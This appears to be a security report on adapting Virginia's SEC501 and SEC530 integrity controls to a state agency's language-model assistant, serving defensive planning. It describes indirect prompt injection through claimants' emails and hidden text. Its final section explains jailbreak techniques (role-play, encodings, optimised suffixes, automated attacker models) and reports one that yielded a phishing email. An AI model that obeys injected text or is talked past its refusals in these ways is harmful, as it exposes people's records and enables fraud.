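# Securing government language models against adversarial attack: what Virginia's SEC 501-09 integrity controls cover and what must be added

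## Virginia's security standard and the parts of a language-model system

SEC 501-09 is the ninth revision of the Commonwealth of Virginia's Information Security Standard, which sets security requirements for state bodies' computer systems. The Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which issues the state's security and AI standards, published it in February 2015. VITA serves 65 state agencies and 55,000 executive-branch employees, according to the public broadcaster WHRO (2026). The standard's chapter on system and information integrity covers software flaws, malicious code and malformed input. VITA wrote that chapter for software whose behaviour programmers fix in advance, though an agency worried about someone manipulating its language model would probably look there first. A language model's behaviour depends partly on its input text, so anyone who can supply some of that text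 has some chance of steering the model.

### The standard and its successors

VITA's *Information Security Standard* (2016), version 9.1 of SEC501, sets minimum requirements. An agency may write its own standard, as long as that standard protects systems at least as well. The stated scope covers the executive, legislative and judicial branches, independent agencies and institutions of higher education. Local governments may use the standard as guidance. When an agency buys a service from a supplier, the agency head remains accountable, and the agency must hold the supplier to the standard through a written agreement. This matters for language models because an agency is much more likely to rent one from a company than to train its own.

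The current standard names higher education in its scope, but it is unclear whether universities are actually covered. In VITA's *September 3 Meeting presentation* (2025), officials told the state's information security officers that the underlying statute has exclusions for higher education and authorities. A university that needs a firm answer will have to ask VITA.

Version 9.1 also exempts experimental systems and systems under development, which could include a language-model pilot, as long as they add no risk to production systems. VITA's *Information Security Standard* (2023), the first edition of the successor standard SEC530, narrows this exemption considerably by requiring any test environment that contains production data, even an old copy, to comply.

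Each requirement is a numbered control, such as SI-10 on input validation, that a system must meet and an assessor can check. VITA based its catalogue of controls on Special Publication 800-53, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal systems, and version 9.1 follows the fourth revision of that publication. VITA kept NIST's numbering and much of its wording. Where NIST leaves a blank for each organisation to fill, VITA sometimes filled it (usually with "on an annual basis") and sometimes left it for the agency to fill. VITA struck out some controls with the note "Withdrawn: Not applicable to COV" (Commonwealth of Virginia) and added a few of its own with the suffix -COV. Under CA-3-COV, for instance, the owner of a sensitive system that shares data with outside bodies must document which data it shares and in which direction they flow.

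Sensitive systems must also meet extra requirements called control enhancements. A system is sensitive if any of its data is rated high for confidentiality, integrity or availability. VITA's sample table rates medical records high on all three, so a system that handles disability claims will almost certainly count as sensitive.

The standard dates from December 2001 and took its present form in November 2012, when VITA rewrote it around NIST's catalogue as revision 7. Revision 9 followed in February 2015. Version 9.1, of December 2016, was an administrative update with no substantive change, so its wording can be used for revision 9 as well. The last version was 12.0, VITA's *Information Security Standard* (2022), published in August of that year. It changed the password rules but was still based on NIST's fourth revision, although NIST had published a fifth two years earlier. SEC530 replaced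 it on 28 September 2023, with compliance due by 31 March 2024. The new standard follows NIST's fifth revision and incorporates SEC525, which had covered hosted systems separately.

VITA has revised SEC530 at least once since then. VITA's *Information Technology Resource Management (ITRM) Supporting Documents* lists the current edition as SEC530.01.1. The numbering suggests a small change, perhaps the update reported in VITA's *July 9 Meeting Presentation* (2025), which made the data classification language refer to a new standard, SEC540. NIST (2025) also updated the federal catalogue, issuing release 5.2.0 in August 2025, mainly to improve the security of software updates and patches.

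A new system must meet SEC530 in its current edition. The 2015 text still matters because other rules cite it or other versions of SEC501. The State Board of Juvenile Justice filed version 9.1 in May 2017 as a reference document for its regulations on juvenile records. Southwest Virginia Higher Education Center's *Information Technology Resource Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) lists SEC530 among its acronyms but takes its requirements from SEC501. The University of Mary Washington names an older text, SEC 501-7.1, as its standard, whereas Norfolk State University's *Policies* follow SEC530. VITA itself changed the references in its audit rules from SEC501 to SEC530 only with its *Information Technology Security Audit Standard* (2025), two years after the replacement. Anyone who receives a security case that cites "SEC501" should find out which version the writer meant and then check each control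 against SEC530.

Neither standard gives agencies much help with particular technologies. VITA deliberately keeps the wording technology-neutral, as its officials explained in September 2025, and SEC530 has 244 controls with parts that agencies define for themselves. An agency therefore has to decide, for example, what input validation should mean for a system whose input is ordinary English.

### What authorisation means

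A system that meets the controls still needs approval before it begins operating. Under control CA-6, in chapter 8.4 of version 9.1, an agency names a senior executive or manager as authorising official to give that approval, and the agency renews it every year, or sooner if the environment changes. The official considers the controls in place and what could still go wrong, then explicitly accepts the residual risk, which is the risk the controls do not remove. VITA requires the official to be a Commonwealth employee, so a vendor's certificate cannot replace the official's decision.

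The official bases the decision on an authorisation package. Under VITA's guidance on CA-6, the package contains the security plan, the security assessment report, and the plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. By version 9.1, however, VITA had withdrawn CA-2, which requires someone to assess the system and write the report, and CA-5, which requires the plan of action. It had also withdrawn CA-8, which covers penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to see whether they can get in. An agency could therefore comply fully with chapter 8.4 and still authorise a system that nobody had tried to break into.

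Other parts of the standard partly make up for this. The agency head or security officer must review the security plan of every sensitive system, and CA-7 calls for continuous monitoring, with a status report at least every 120 days. The audit standard also requires audits of sensitive systems, but only once every three years, and a vendor may replace a language model several times in that period. None of these steps tests the finished system by deliberately attacking it before launch. Later versions of the standard improved on this. VITA added a requirement to CA-8 in 2018, and VITA's *October 1 Meeting Presentation* (2025) describes its security architects' plans for forms to help agencies comply with CA-2, which is evidently in force again.

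The federal counterpart is the authorisation to operate, or ATO. It rests on the same control, and VITA copied NIST's guidance closely, even keeping the wording that has the official accept risk to "the Nation". The two differ in the evidence that supports the official's decision. NIST's baselines, the sets of controls from which federal agencies start, include the assessment and the plan of action for every system, and penetration testing for systems where a failure would do the most harm. A federal official should therefore have an assessor's findings before signing. Virginia was stricter on timing, since VITA set the renewal interval at a year and NIST leaves it to each organisation.

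FedRAMP, the federal government's central programme for cloud services, sets many of the values that NIST's controls leave blank and lists them in its *Rev5 Control Guidance*. VITA's officials told agencies that this kind of federal compliance makes it easier to meet Virginia's requirements. Such compliance can supply evidence about the vendor's part of a language-model system, but not about the documents, permissions and connections that the agency adds, which vary from one office to the next.

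An agency that cannot meet a requirement as written may ask the state's chief information security officer for an exception. The request must state the business need, the scope, the mitigating safeguards, the residual risks and a fixed duration, and the agency head must accept those risks in writing. VITA's auditors list the lack of an exception for a known control failure among their ten most common findings.

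### The parts of a deployed language model

In a hypothetical example, a state benefits office sets up an assistant for its caseworkers. A caseworker can ask it whether a household qualifies for a payment, have it summarise letters and emails from a claimant, or tell it to write and send a reply.

At the centre of the assistant is the model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token,

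$$P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer grows in this way, one token at a time.

A developer sets the weights in stages. During training, the developer adjusts them so that the model assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it, adjusting the weights with smaller sets of chosen examples and ratings of the model's answers until it usually follows instructions and declines certain requests. The benefits office rents a model that has been through both stages. The office could pay for more fine-tuning on its own records, but even then nobody there could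 tell from the weights how the model will respond to a given letter.

The office does control the material around the model. It writes a system prompt, which is text that software places before every conversation. This one describes the assistant's job and forbids it to reveal one claimant's details to another. The prompt and any other text the model is to use for its answer must fit together in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at one time.

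The office's benefit manuals, memos and past decisions are too long for that. They are kept in a retrieval store, a collection of documents that software searches whenever a caseworker asks a question. The software pastes the best-matching passages into the context window, and the model uses them to answer.

The model can only produce text, so it needs other software to act. It writes a request in an agreed format, called a tool call, and the surrounding software opens the case record or sends the email, then adds the result to the model's context window. An agent is a system that repeats this loop many times, with the model choosing each step based on the last result. VITA's plans for 2026 included updating its AI standard for agents.

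The model receives the system prompt, the caseworker's question, the passages from the manual, the claimant's email and the case record as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show which parts came from the office and which from elsewhere, and developers fine-tune models to give the office's parts precedence. But the markers are tokens too, and the precedence is a learned tendency that holds most of the time. Nothing in the computation prevents the model from treating a sentence in the claimant's email as an instruction. An ordinary program keeps its code separate from the data it handles, and a careful programmer can ensure that a claimant's surname never runs as a command, but no one has an equivalent guarantee for a language model.

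### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is how well a model or system keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail, whereas ordinary reliability is how well it behaves when nobody is. An assistant that misquotes an income limit on a routine question has a reliability problem. One that quotes every limit correctly but sends a stranger's case file to an address it found in an email is reliable but not robust.

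Measuring the two takes different methods. Write $f(x) = 1$ if the assistant fails on input $x$, and $f(x) = 0$ otherwise. For reliability, a tester samples from $D$, the mix of questions and letters that the office really receives, and estimates the average failure rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[f(x)].$$

An attacker has no reason to sample from $D$. Out of the set $A$ of all inputs that they could get to the assistant, they need only one that works, so what matters is

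$$\max_{x \in A} f(x).$$

If the assistant mishandles one ordinary letter in ten thousand and receives 200 letters a day, it makes a mistake about every fifty days, which a benefits office might well tolerate. But an attacker who discovers what was odd about that one letter can send a copy every morning. The authorising official therefore learns very little about attacks from a 99.99% success rate in a normal acceptance test. Testers can't compute the maximum either, because $A$ contains far more texts than they could try. They have to search for failures as an attacker would, and finding none is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

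It also matters whether one is judging the model or the whole system. Suppose a planted sentence leads the model to request an email to every claimant on file. The model has failed, but the system has not if the surrounding software requires a caseworker's approval to send anything and the caseworker notices the problem and refuses.

The standard's vocabulary fits this kind of failure poorly. In version 9.1, a system's integrity rating reflects how much harm unauthorised modification would do, but someone can mislead the benefits assistant with an email without modifying anything first. The weights, the system prompt and the manuals can all be as the office approved them, so a check for tampering would pass even while the assistant was sending the file.

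## What the system-integrity controls require

Version 9.1 does not require anyone to check for tampering. Of the seventeen system and information integrity controls, SI-1 to SI-17, VITA marked nine "Not applicable to COV" and merged a tenth, SI-9, into the access controls. Of the remaining seven, SI-1 requires each agency to write an integrity policy and review it annually. The other six deal with flaws, malicious code, monitoring, alerts, spam and input. All six apply to the benefits assistant, which runs on ordinary servers and reads ordinary mail. But each relies on an assumption about what an attack looks like, and these assumptions mostly hold for the assistant's servers and fail for its model.

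### Flaws and malicious code

Under SI-2, an agency must identify, report and correct flaws in its systems. It must test updates for effectiveness and side effects, then install the security-relevant ones within 90 days of their release. VITA added SI-2-COV, which requires agencies to apply every security update a publisher issues within the same 90 days and bans products that the publisher no longer patches. The standard keeps none of NIST's enhancements to SI-2 as separate requirements, so sensitive systems have the same 90-day deadline as any other.

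These rules work because developers can usually locate and fix a flaw in ordinary software. VITA's guidance refers agencies to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures database, a public catalogue of known weaknesses in particular products. The publisher corrects the faulty code and the agency installs the correction. The assistant includes software of this kind, such as the search program for the retrieval store and the connector that opens case records. But if the model follows an instruction that someone planted in a claimant's email, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The vendor can fine-tune the model to make this less likely, but fine-tuning does not rule it out and may change the model's other answers.

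Testing for side effects therefore matters more for a new model than for a normal patch, and it is also easier to miss. The office rents its model over a network, so the vendor may be able to replace the model's weights without the office installing anything, which would not trigger the office's patching procedure. The ban on unsupported products could cover an old model that an agency runs on its own servers, but a model whose developer never promised patches has no clear end-of-life date.

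SI-3 requires an agency to place malicious code protection at the points where data enters and leaves a system, such as firewalls, mail servers and workstations. The protection must scan the system at least once a week and scan files from outside as users download, open or run them. When it finds malicious code, it must quarantine the code and alert an administrator. For sensitive systems, the agency must also manage the protection centrally and have it update automatically.

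VITA added twelve further rules in SI-3-COV. One requires new or sanitised media, "e.g. diskettes", for distributing software. A more useful one forbids anyone to install software until the agency's information security officer or a designee has approved it, which gives the officer a chance to review a new model or tool before it is installed. Another forbids users to knowingly spread malicious programs and gives opening attachments from unknown sources as an example. Staff in a benefits office routinely open attachments from people they don't know, and the assistant now reads them too. Users also may not experiment with malicious programs, and the examples include phishing software. An attack text for a language model is probably not a "program", but a tester would be wise to get written permission before trying one on the assistant.

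VITA's examples of malicious code are viruses, worms, Trojan horses and spyware, which all do harm when a computer runs them. Scanners look for patterns from known malicious files or for sources with a bad reputation. An email that tells the assistant to forward a case file contains no program and would be harmless on a computer without a language model, so a scanner can work correctly and still let it through.

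VITA comes closer to the problem in its guidance to SI-3, where it acknowledges that traditional scanners cannot always find logic bombs and back doors in custom-built software. It advises agencies to rely on secure coding, trusted procurement and monitoring, so that software does only what they intend. This is good advice for language models too, but because it is only guidance, it gives an assessor nothing definite to check.

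### Monitoring, alerts and spam

SI-4 requires an agency to monitor its systems for attacks, signs of possible attacks and unauthorised connections, and to identify unauthorised use. The agency chooses its own monitoring objectives and techniques. For a sensitive system, it must also monitor inbound and outbound traffic for unusual or unauthorised activity. It builds profiles of common traffic, uses them to tune its monitoring devices, and correlates data from its tools.

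This approach catches attackers whose traffic departs from the profile, for example by copying a whole database to an unfamiliar server at night. It could miss an attack through the assistant, which reads claimants' emails and drafts replies every day. If a planted instruction makes the assistant attach another household's file to a reply, the network carries one more email of normal size, sent from an authorised account through an authorised mail server.

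The open wording of SI-4 allows the office to set a stronger monitoring objective, such as detecting whenever the assistant opens a case record unrelated to the letter it is summarising. But an office that monitors only its network connections can also claim to comply, so anyone judging the security case should read the actual objectives.

SI-5 requires an agency to receive security alerts and directives from outside organisations, pass them to the people who need them, and carry out the directives on time or report how far it has fallen short. An alert is easy to act on when it names a product and a version. But many of the assistant's weaknesses will come from the combination of one office's prompt, documents and permissions, and outside organisations are unlikely to issue alerts about those. The office could still add the model vendor's notices to its sources with very little effort.

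SI-8 requires spam protection at entry and exit points to detect unsolicited messages and act on them. A filter might stop hostile text sent to every address in the agency, but it is unlikely to stop a claimant's reply to a letter from the office, since the office asked for that reply.

### Input validation

SI-10 in version 9.1 consists of one sentence: "The information system checks the validity of information inputs." VITA explains in the guidance that this means checking things like character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values. VITA also describes the attack the control should prevent. A program builds a structured message, such as a database query, from text a user typed. If the program does not encode the text properly, an attacker can include characters that the receiving component will interpret as a command.

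VITA added two enhancements for sensitive systems in revision 9. The agency must review and resolve validation errors within 30 days of discovering them, and the system must behave in a predictable and documented way when it receives invalid input.

These requirements depend on someone being able to specify valid input. That is easy for a case number, which might be eight digits. The office can limit the file type and length of a claimant's letter, but it must accept whatever the claimant writes, so a letter with a planted instruction is as valid as any other. The enhancement on predictable behaviour doesn't help, because it applies only after the system has recognised an input as invalid.

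An agency can report SI-10 as fully implemented when an assessor has confirmed only that a web form rejects malformed case numbers. The security plan should therefore list every input the agency checks and what it checks for, including the emails, attachments and retrieved passages that reach the model.

### The controls that Virginia left out

VITA does not explain why it marked nine controls as not applicable. The label removes the requirement to implement a control but does not reduce the risk that the control addresses. Because the standard is a minimum, an agency may still adopt any of the nine.

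Four of the system-integrity controls would be particularly relevant to the assistant. Under SI-6, an agency verifies that its security functions work. SI-7 calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information. SI-11 keeps error messages from revealing anything an attacker could exploit. As NIST's catalogue describes it, SI-15 filters output by checking that what a program produces is consistent with the expected content.

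SI-15 is probably the most serious omission. A manipulated model does harm through its output, which is either an answer to a caseworker or a tool call, and a check at that point can work regardless of how the attacker got in. SI-15 shares some of SI-10's difficulty, because nobody can fully specify what a free-text reply should contain. But a tool call follows an agreed format, so software can easily check, for example, whether the recipient of an email is the claimant in the open case.

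The remaining five controls cover handling and retaining output, replacing components before they fail, regularly refreshing components from a trusted source, memory protection, and fail-safe procedures.

VITA also left in references to the missing controls. It withdrew SC-14, on protecting publicly accessible systems, because nine other controls supposedly provide the same capability, but it had also withdrawn one of those nine, SI-7. The guidance for SI-3 recommends "comprehensive software integrity controls", and its related controls include SI-7. A writer who follows these references may well assume that the standard covers tampering somewhere.

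SC-28, in the chapter on system and communications protection, requires a system to protect the confidentiality and integrity of information at rest, meaning information on a storage device. VITA includes system information such as configurations and filtering rules, so the control should extend to the assistant's system prompt, manuals and past decisions. Suggested methods include write-once storage and scanning shared files. But SC-28 sets no schedule for checking whether the protection has worked, and it does not apply to text that has left storage and entered the context window.

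### What SEC530 changed

VITA rebuilt the chapter for SEC530 in 2023, and the requirements have hardly changed since. The revision history in VITA's *SEC530 Information Security Standard* (2025) lists two later editions. Edition 01.1 (September 2024) made only administrative changes, and edition 01.2 (June 2025) added the references to the data classification standard. Both VITA's list of standards and the preface to the 01.2 text still show 01.1, so a security case should give the edition's date as well as its number.

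The table compares version 9.1 with SEC530. Numbers in brackets are control enhancements, which in version 9.1 apply to sensitive systems.

| Control | SEC 501-09.1 | SEC530 |
|---|---|---|
| SI-2 Flaw remediation | Security updates within 90 days; no unsupported products | Within 30 days, or another period that VITA's security directorate approves; automatic installation (5); removal of old versions (6); no unsupported products |
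| SI-3 Malicious code | Scans at least weekly, and of outside files on arrival or use | Agency sets the interval for periodic scans; annual test with harmless code (6) |
| SI-4 Monitoring | Agency sets objectives; traffic profiles (13); correlation of tools (16) | Adds analysis of detected events, near real-time tools (2), alerts (5) and annual tests of the tools (9) |
| SI-5 Alerts | Receive, pass on and act on alerts and directives | Essentially the same |
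| SI-6 Function verification | Not applicable | At least every 90 days; shut the system down if anomalies appear |
| SI-7 Software and information integrity | Not applicable | Tools to detect unauthorised changes; checks at startup and at least every 7 days (1); no process unsupervised for over 24 hours (16) |
| SI-8 Spam | Update filters when new releases appear | Adds daily automatic updates (2) and filters that learn (3) |
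| SI-10 Input validation | Check inputs; resolve errors within 30 days (2); predictable behaviour (3) | Check the inputs that the agency names; keeps (2) and (3); prevent injection of untrusted data (6) |
| SI-11 Error handling | Not applicable | Restored |
| SI-12 Information retention | Not applicable | Restored |
| SI-15 Output filtering | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| SI-16 Memory protection | Not applicable | Restored |
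| SI-20 Tainting | Not in the catalogue | Planted data that shows when information has leaked |

SEC530 no longer labels its enhancements "for sensitive systems." Instead, VITA publishes separate security-plan templates for sensitive and non-sensitive systems, and the benefits office should start from the sensitive one. The office should also describe its own arrangements in its integrity policy, because VITA now warns that "simply restating controls" is not a policy.

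The 2023 text required updates "within at least 30 days", which is unclear, and VITA deleted "at least" in the next edition. In practice, the deadline depends on severity. In July 2025, VITA told security officers to apply patches for high and critical vulnerabilities within 30 days and to finish non-security and low-severity patching within 90. Fewer than 10% of patches are in the high and critical group. An agency needs a security exception to delay patches for its own applications beyond the 30-day cycle. To meet the new deadline, VITA moved from one patch cycle a month to two and cut the testing period before production from two weeks to one.

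Faster patching is good for the assistant's servers, but less clearly good for its model. A week is probably enough time to find out that a server no longer starts, but it may be too short to find out that a new model misreads an income rule or follows planted instructions more readily than the old one. Two of the restored enhancements could make this worse if the office treats a new model as a security update. SI-2(5) would require the office to install the new model automatically, and SI-2(6) would require it to remove the old one, which it might want to go back to. The security plan should state whether a change of model counts as an update under SI-2 and who tests it.

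SI-6 could be more useful for securing the assistant than its general wording suggests, because the agency decides which security functions to verify. The office could name the step where a caseworker approves outgoing email. It would then have to show at least every 90 days that the assistant cannot send anything without that step. However, an office that names only its login screen and encryption also meets the requirement.

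SI-7 supplies the check for tampering that version 9.1 lacked. The agency lists the software and information to protect, and its tools check for unauthorised changes at startup and at least once a week. SI-7(6) requires cryptographic mechanisms, typically a hash. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The office can hash its own system prompt and manuals, but only the vendor holds the weights of a rented model, so the vendor would have to check those and report the result. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since somebody approved it, and an attacker may have poisoned it before then.

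SI-7(16) prohibits processes from running without supervision for more than 24 hours, but this is a weak limit on autonomous agents. VITA explains that the control is meant for processes with a known normal running time, which an agent with open-ended tasks may not have. Supervision can also consist of a timer in the operating system or an automated response, with no person involved. And a language model can send a case file to the wrong address within seconds, long before the 24 hours are up. An agency that wants a person to watch its agents will have to write that rule itself.

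SEC530 relaxes one part of SI-10 and adds a new requirement. Version 9.1 requires a system to check its inputs and does not limit which ones, whereas SEC530 lets the agency name the inputs it will check. An office could therefore leave claimants' letters off the list and still comply. The new requirement, SI-10(6), is that agencies prevent injections of untrusted data. VITA suggests two techniques. A parameterised interface passes data to a program separately from the commands, so the data cannot change what the commands mean. Output escaping marks special characters so that the receiving program treats them as plain data. Both techniques protect the assistant's database, but neither gives the language model the same protection, because the model has no separate channel for data.

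VITA still marks SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, as not applicable. The office could hardly apply this enhancement to claimants' letters, which it has to read, but it could apply it to the retrieval store by accepting documents only from staff who maintain the manuals.

Under SI-4(4), VITA now also mentions the unauthorised use of legitimate code or credentials, which fairly describes a manipulated assistant that sends email from its own account. But VITA left out SI-4(18), which covers detecting the covert removal of data. In the annual test under SI-3(6), the agency introduces harmless code to see whether its scanners detect it and staff report it. An office could usefully run the same test with a harmless planted instruction, although VITA does not require this.

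SI-13 to SI-15, SI-17 to SI-19 and SI-21 to SI-23 do not apply. SI-20, on tainting, is in force and suits the assistant well. Tainting means planting false data in an agency's systems so that the agency can tell when someone has taken information out. In the simplest version, the benefits office could add a few fictitious claimants, with email addresses, to an internal database and watch for messages to those addresses. No genuine correspondence would use them, so a message to one would show that data had leaked, though the office would still have to work out whether the assistant was responsible.

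The next chapter of SEC530, on supply-chain risk, is a single line that marks the entire control family as not applicable. That is a considerable gap for an agency whose model, and perhaps much of the surrounding software, comes from outside companies. SEC530 also predates release 5.2.0 of the federal catalogue, in which NIST revised its material on developer testing, software integrity and updates.

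### Help from other families

Some controls outside the SI family protect the assistant better, mainly because they do not depend on recognising an attack. AC-6 requires least privilege, which limits users to the access they need for their work. NIST's wording also covers processes that act on behalf of users, as the assistant does. If the software lets the assistant open only the case that the caseworker is handling, a planted instruction cannot make it fetch anyone else's file, however the instruction is worded. In revision 9, VITA added four enhancements to AC-6. In NIST's numbering, these restrict privileged accounts, require reviews of users' privileges, log the use of privileged functions and prevent ordinary users from running those functions.

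SC-7 controls traffic at a system's boundaries. Revision 9 added a requirement to put publicly accessible components on separate subnetworks and an enhancement that restricts incoming traffic. Under SC-7, the office could limit the assistant's server to connecting with the case system and the mail gateway. This would stop the assistant from sending data directly to an attacker's website, but not from emailing it through the gateway. SEC530 also adds SC-44, which requires a detonation chamber for systems that support incident response. The chamber is an isolated environment where staff can safely open suspicious attachments. A letter with instructions for a language model would do nothing there unless the chamber contained a language model.

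SA-11 requires a system's developer to test it, produce evidence of the testing and correct any flaws found. Revision 9 added manual code review, attack surface review and a check that the testing covers enough. Nobody can review a model's weights line by line, so the code review applies only to the software around the model. An attack surface review works much better for a language model. For the assistant, it would list every place where text from outside the office can reach the model and every action the model can request. The vendor cannot compile this list alone, because the office chose the documents and connected the tools.

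## Drawing the system boundary and listing the attacks

A security case should start from the same list but also cover text from inside the office, data and model files. It should also record who can write to each path, because otherwise nobody can tell who could carry out which attacks.

VITA's rules come close to requiring this. For every sensitive system, version 9.1 requires the agency to document the boundaries, keep that record current and have someone maintain network diagrams. Under PL-2, the security plan must define the authorisation boundary and describe connections to other systems. But a network diagram shows which machines exchange traffic, not which text enters the context window. A policy page, a caseworker's question and a claimant's email may all reach the model from the same server in the same request.

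Interconnection agreements are also a poor starting point. CA-3 requires them for dedicated connections between systems, and VITA's guidance exempts email. An office that drew its diagram from those agreements would include the model's vendor but omit email, the one path that anybody can use.

### Tracing the paths

It is easier to start at the context window and work backwards. For each piece of text in the window, the writer asks which program put it there, where that program got it and who can change it at the source, and continues until the answer is a person or an outside organisation. Attachments need particular care, because they can contain text that no caseworker will notice. For example, a chatbot can easily read writing that is nearly the same colour as its background. Dan Han of Virginia Commonwealth University used a picture with such writing to show the state's security officers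 how text can be hidden (VITA, *ISOAG Meeting*, 2025).

The writer then works forwards from the output and can start with Han's questions for anyone assessing an AI tool: which external functions can the model call, what information does it need, and does it need every function it has? The office should also ask where the result of each action goes, since some results come back to the model later.

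The office can check the finished diagram by recording the complete context window for a sample of real messages and labeling the source of every passage. If nobody can label a passage, it came by a path missing from the diagram. The recordings will contain claimants' data, so they need the same protection as the case files.

### The benefits assistant's data flows

The benefits assistant handles 2,000 messages a day, including questions from caseworkers and emails and letters from claimants and new applicants. Its retrieval store holds 40,000 policy pages. The vendor runs the model on its own servers, and the office runs everything else.

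The table gives each flow a trust level from 0 to 3. At level 3, named administrators approve every change. At level 2, any signed-in employee with the right job can write. At level 1, an outside organisation under contract can write, and at level 0, anyone can.

| Flow | Direction | Who can write to it | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | To the model | Two named administrators | 3 |
| Caseworkers' questions | To the model | Signed-in caseworkers | 2 |
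| Policy pages | To the model | Policy staff | 2 |
| Case records: fixed fields | To the model | Caseworkers | 2 |
| Case records: notes and copied letters | To the model | Caseworkers, and claimants whose words they paste in | 0 |
| Emails and attachments | To the model | Anyone with an email address | 0 |
| Weights and model updates | To the model | The vendor | 1 |
| Training data | To the model, before the office rents it | The vendor, and anyone whose text it collected | 0 |
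| Answers and drafts for caseworkers | From the model | The model | Lowest level in the window |
| Searches and record look-ups | From the model | The model | Lowest level in the window |
| Notes saved to case records | From the model | The model | Lowest level in the window |
| Emails to claimants | From the model | The model | Lowest level in the window |

The last four rows follow a simple rule. If the context window holds text from several sources, any of them may have shaped the output, so

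$$t(\text{output}) = \min_i \, t(\text{source}_i),$$

where $t$ is the trust level. When the assistant summarises a claimant's email, the window contains the system prompt at 3, the caseworker's request at 2 and the email at 0, so the summary gets a 0. It keeps that 0 when a caseworker saves it to the case record. Another caseworker may open the record a month later and send the claimant's words back to the model, long after everyone has forgotten the email.

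Applied strictly, the rule gives every output a 0, because the vendor trained the model partly on text that anyone could have written. This is defensible, since *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing the application to limit the damage. But if every output gets a 0, the office loses the useful distinction between tasks that involve an outsider's text and tasks that do not. The office can leave training data out of the minimum as long as the security plan says so and deals with poisoned training data separately.

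The office also has to consider combinations of actions. An assistant that can both open case records and send email can send a household's file to a stranger. Opening a record alone shows nothing to an outsider, and an assistant that could send email but not open records would have little to leak.

Version 9.1 has an easily overlooked requirement for this point in the diagram. AC-3(9), which applies to sensitive systems, forbids releasing information across the system boundary unless safeguards confirm that the release is appropriate. VITA's guidance allows the check to be technical or procedural. The office could use AC-3(9) to justify checking the recipient and attachments of every email the assistant sends, which would partly make up for the missing control on output filtering.

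Each time the assistant looks up a record, the software sends the record's contents out of the office in a request to the model on the vendor's servers. The documentation of shared data that CA-3-COV requires should therefore include the vendor.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Once it has the diagram, the office can use NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST AI 100-2 E2025 (Vassilev et al.), to work out what could go wrong on each path. One part covers predictive systems, such as a model that scores claims for likely fraud, and another covers generative systems, such as the assistant. NIST AI 100-2 E2025 classifies an attack by the stage of the model's life at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

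An attack can occur during training or deployment. A training-stage attack can happen years before the office signs a contract, in data the office will never see. A deployment-stage attack happens while the assistant is working, so the office has some chance of noticing it.

An attacker may have any of four goals:

- Availability breakdown: stopping other people from getting timely use of the system.
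- Integrity violation: making the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants.
- Privacy compromise: obtaining restricted information, which includes the model's weights as well as personal data.
- Misuse enablement: getting round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

VITA rates systems for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which resemble three of NIST's attacker goals, but it has no rating that corresponds to the fourth, misuse. NIST and VITA also use "integrity" differently. An email that makes the assistant misquote an income limit violates integrity in NIST's sense but not in VITA's. A security plan that uses both documents should specify which meaning applies.

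There are four kinds of access, which match the rows of the data-flow table. Someone with training data control can insert or change training examples. The vendor has model control, meaning it can change the weights. Caseworkers have query access, meaning they can question the model and see its answers. Claimants have resource control, which lets them write material that the model will read, but they cannot use the assistant directly. A claimant who gets a reply to every email has something close to query access, because they can read the reply, change the wording and try again.

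An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, meaning full knowledge of the system, to black-box, meaning only what an ordinary user sees. Keeping the design secret gives the office little protection, because attackers can develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then use it on a closed one, and some of these attacks work. Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of the defences in the white-box case, which is the one to test if the office wants to know the worst an attacker could do.

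An email that makes the assistant send out another household's file is, in these terms, a deployment-stage attack on privacy through resource control, and it might need only black-box knowledge. Working through the table row by row produces a fairly complete list of attacks on the model.

The taxonomy leaves out conventional attacks on the servers and networks around a model, so a list of attacks based on it is incomplete. It also gives no likelihoods and does not define how much risk is tolerable. The likelihoods belong in the risk assessment that VITA requires for each sensitive system at least every three years, with an annual self-assessment in between.

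Each attack in the taxonomy has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, which a security case can use for cross-references. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on the first page of the index to Vassilev and colleagues, so it is worth checking the correction before copying identifiers from there.

NIST is also connecting the taxonomy to its control catalogue. The taxonomy is the only publication that NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists as directly related to the overlay project. An overlay is a published set of catalogue controls, selected and adjusted for one kind of system, and PL-2 requires a security plan to identify any relevant overlays. The assistant fits the "AI agent systems" category in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* better than plain generative AI, because it takes actions as well as generating text.

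### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its rules forbid. It can work because fine-tuning makes a refusal likely but not certain. Some attackers set the model's tendency to follow instructions against its tendency to refuse, for example by asking it to play a role. Others put the request in a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as an encoding or a less common language.

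Attackers can also automate the search. If $x$ is the forbidden request and $y$ is the opening of a compliant answer, a program looks for extra text $s$ that solves

$$\max_s \; P_\theta(y \mid x, s).$$

Once the model starts to comply, it tends to continue. In another method, one model writes the attempts and a second judges the results. This method requires no access to the target's weights.

Han's talk included a successful jailbreak in June 2025. He sent a chatbot an encoded request for a phishing email, and it returned the email with a disclaimer, along with code for sending it automatically. One success doesn't show how often such attacks work. Vassilev and colleagues judged in March 2025 that current models were still highly vulnerable to direct attacks of this kind, but models have changed a lot since then, so the office should ask its vendor for the current attack success rate on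 the exact version it rents.

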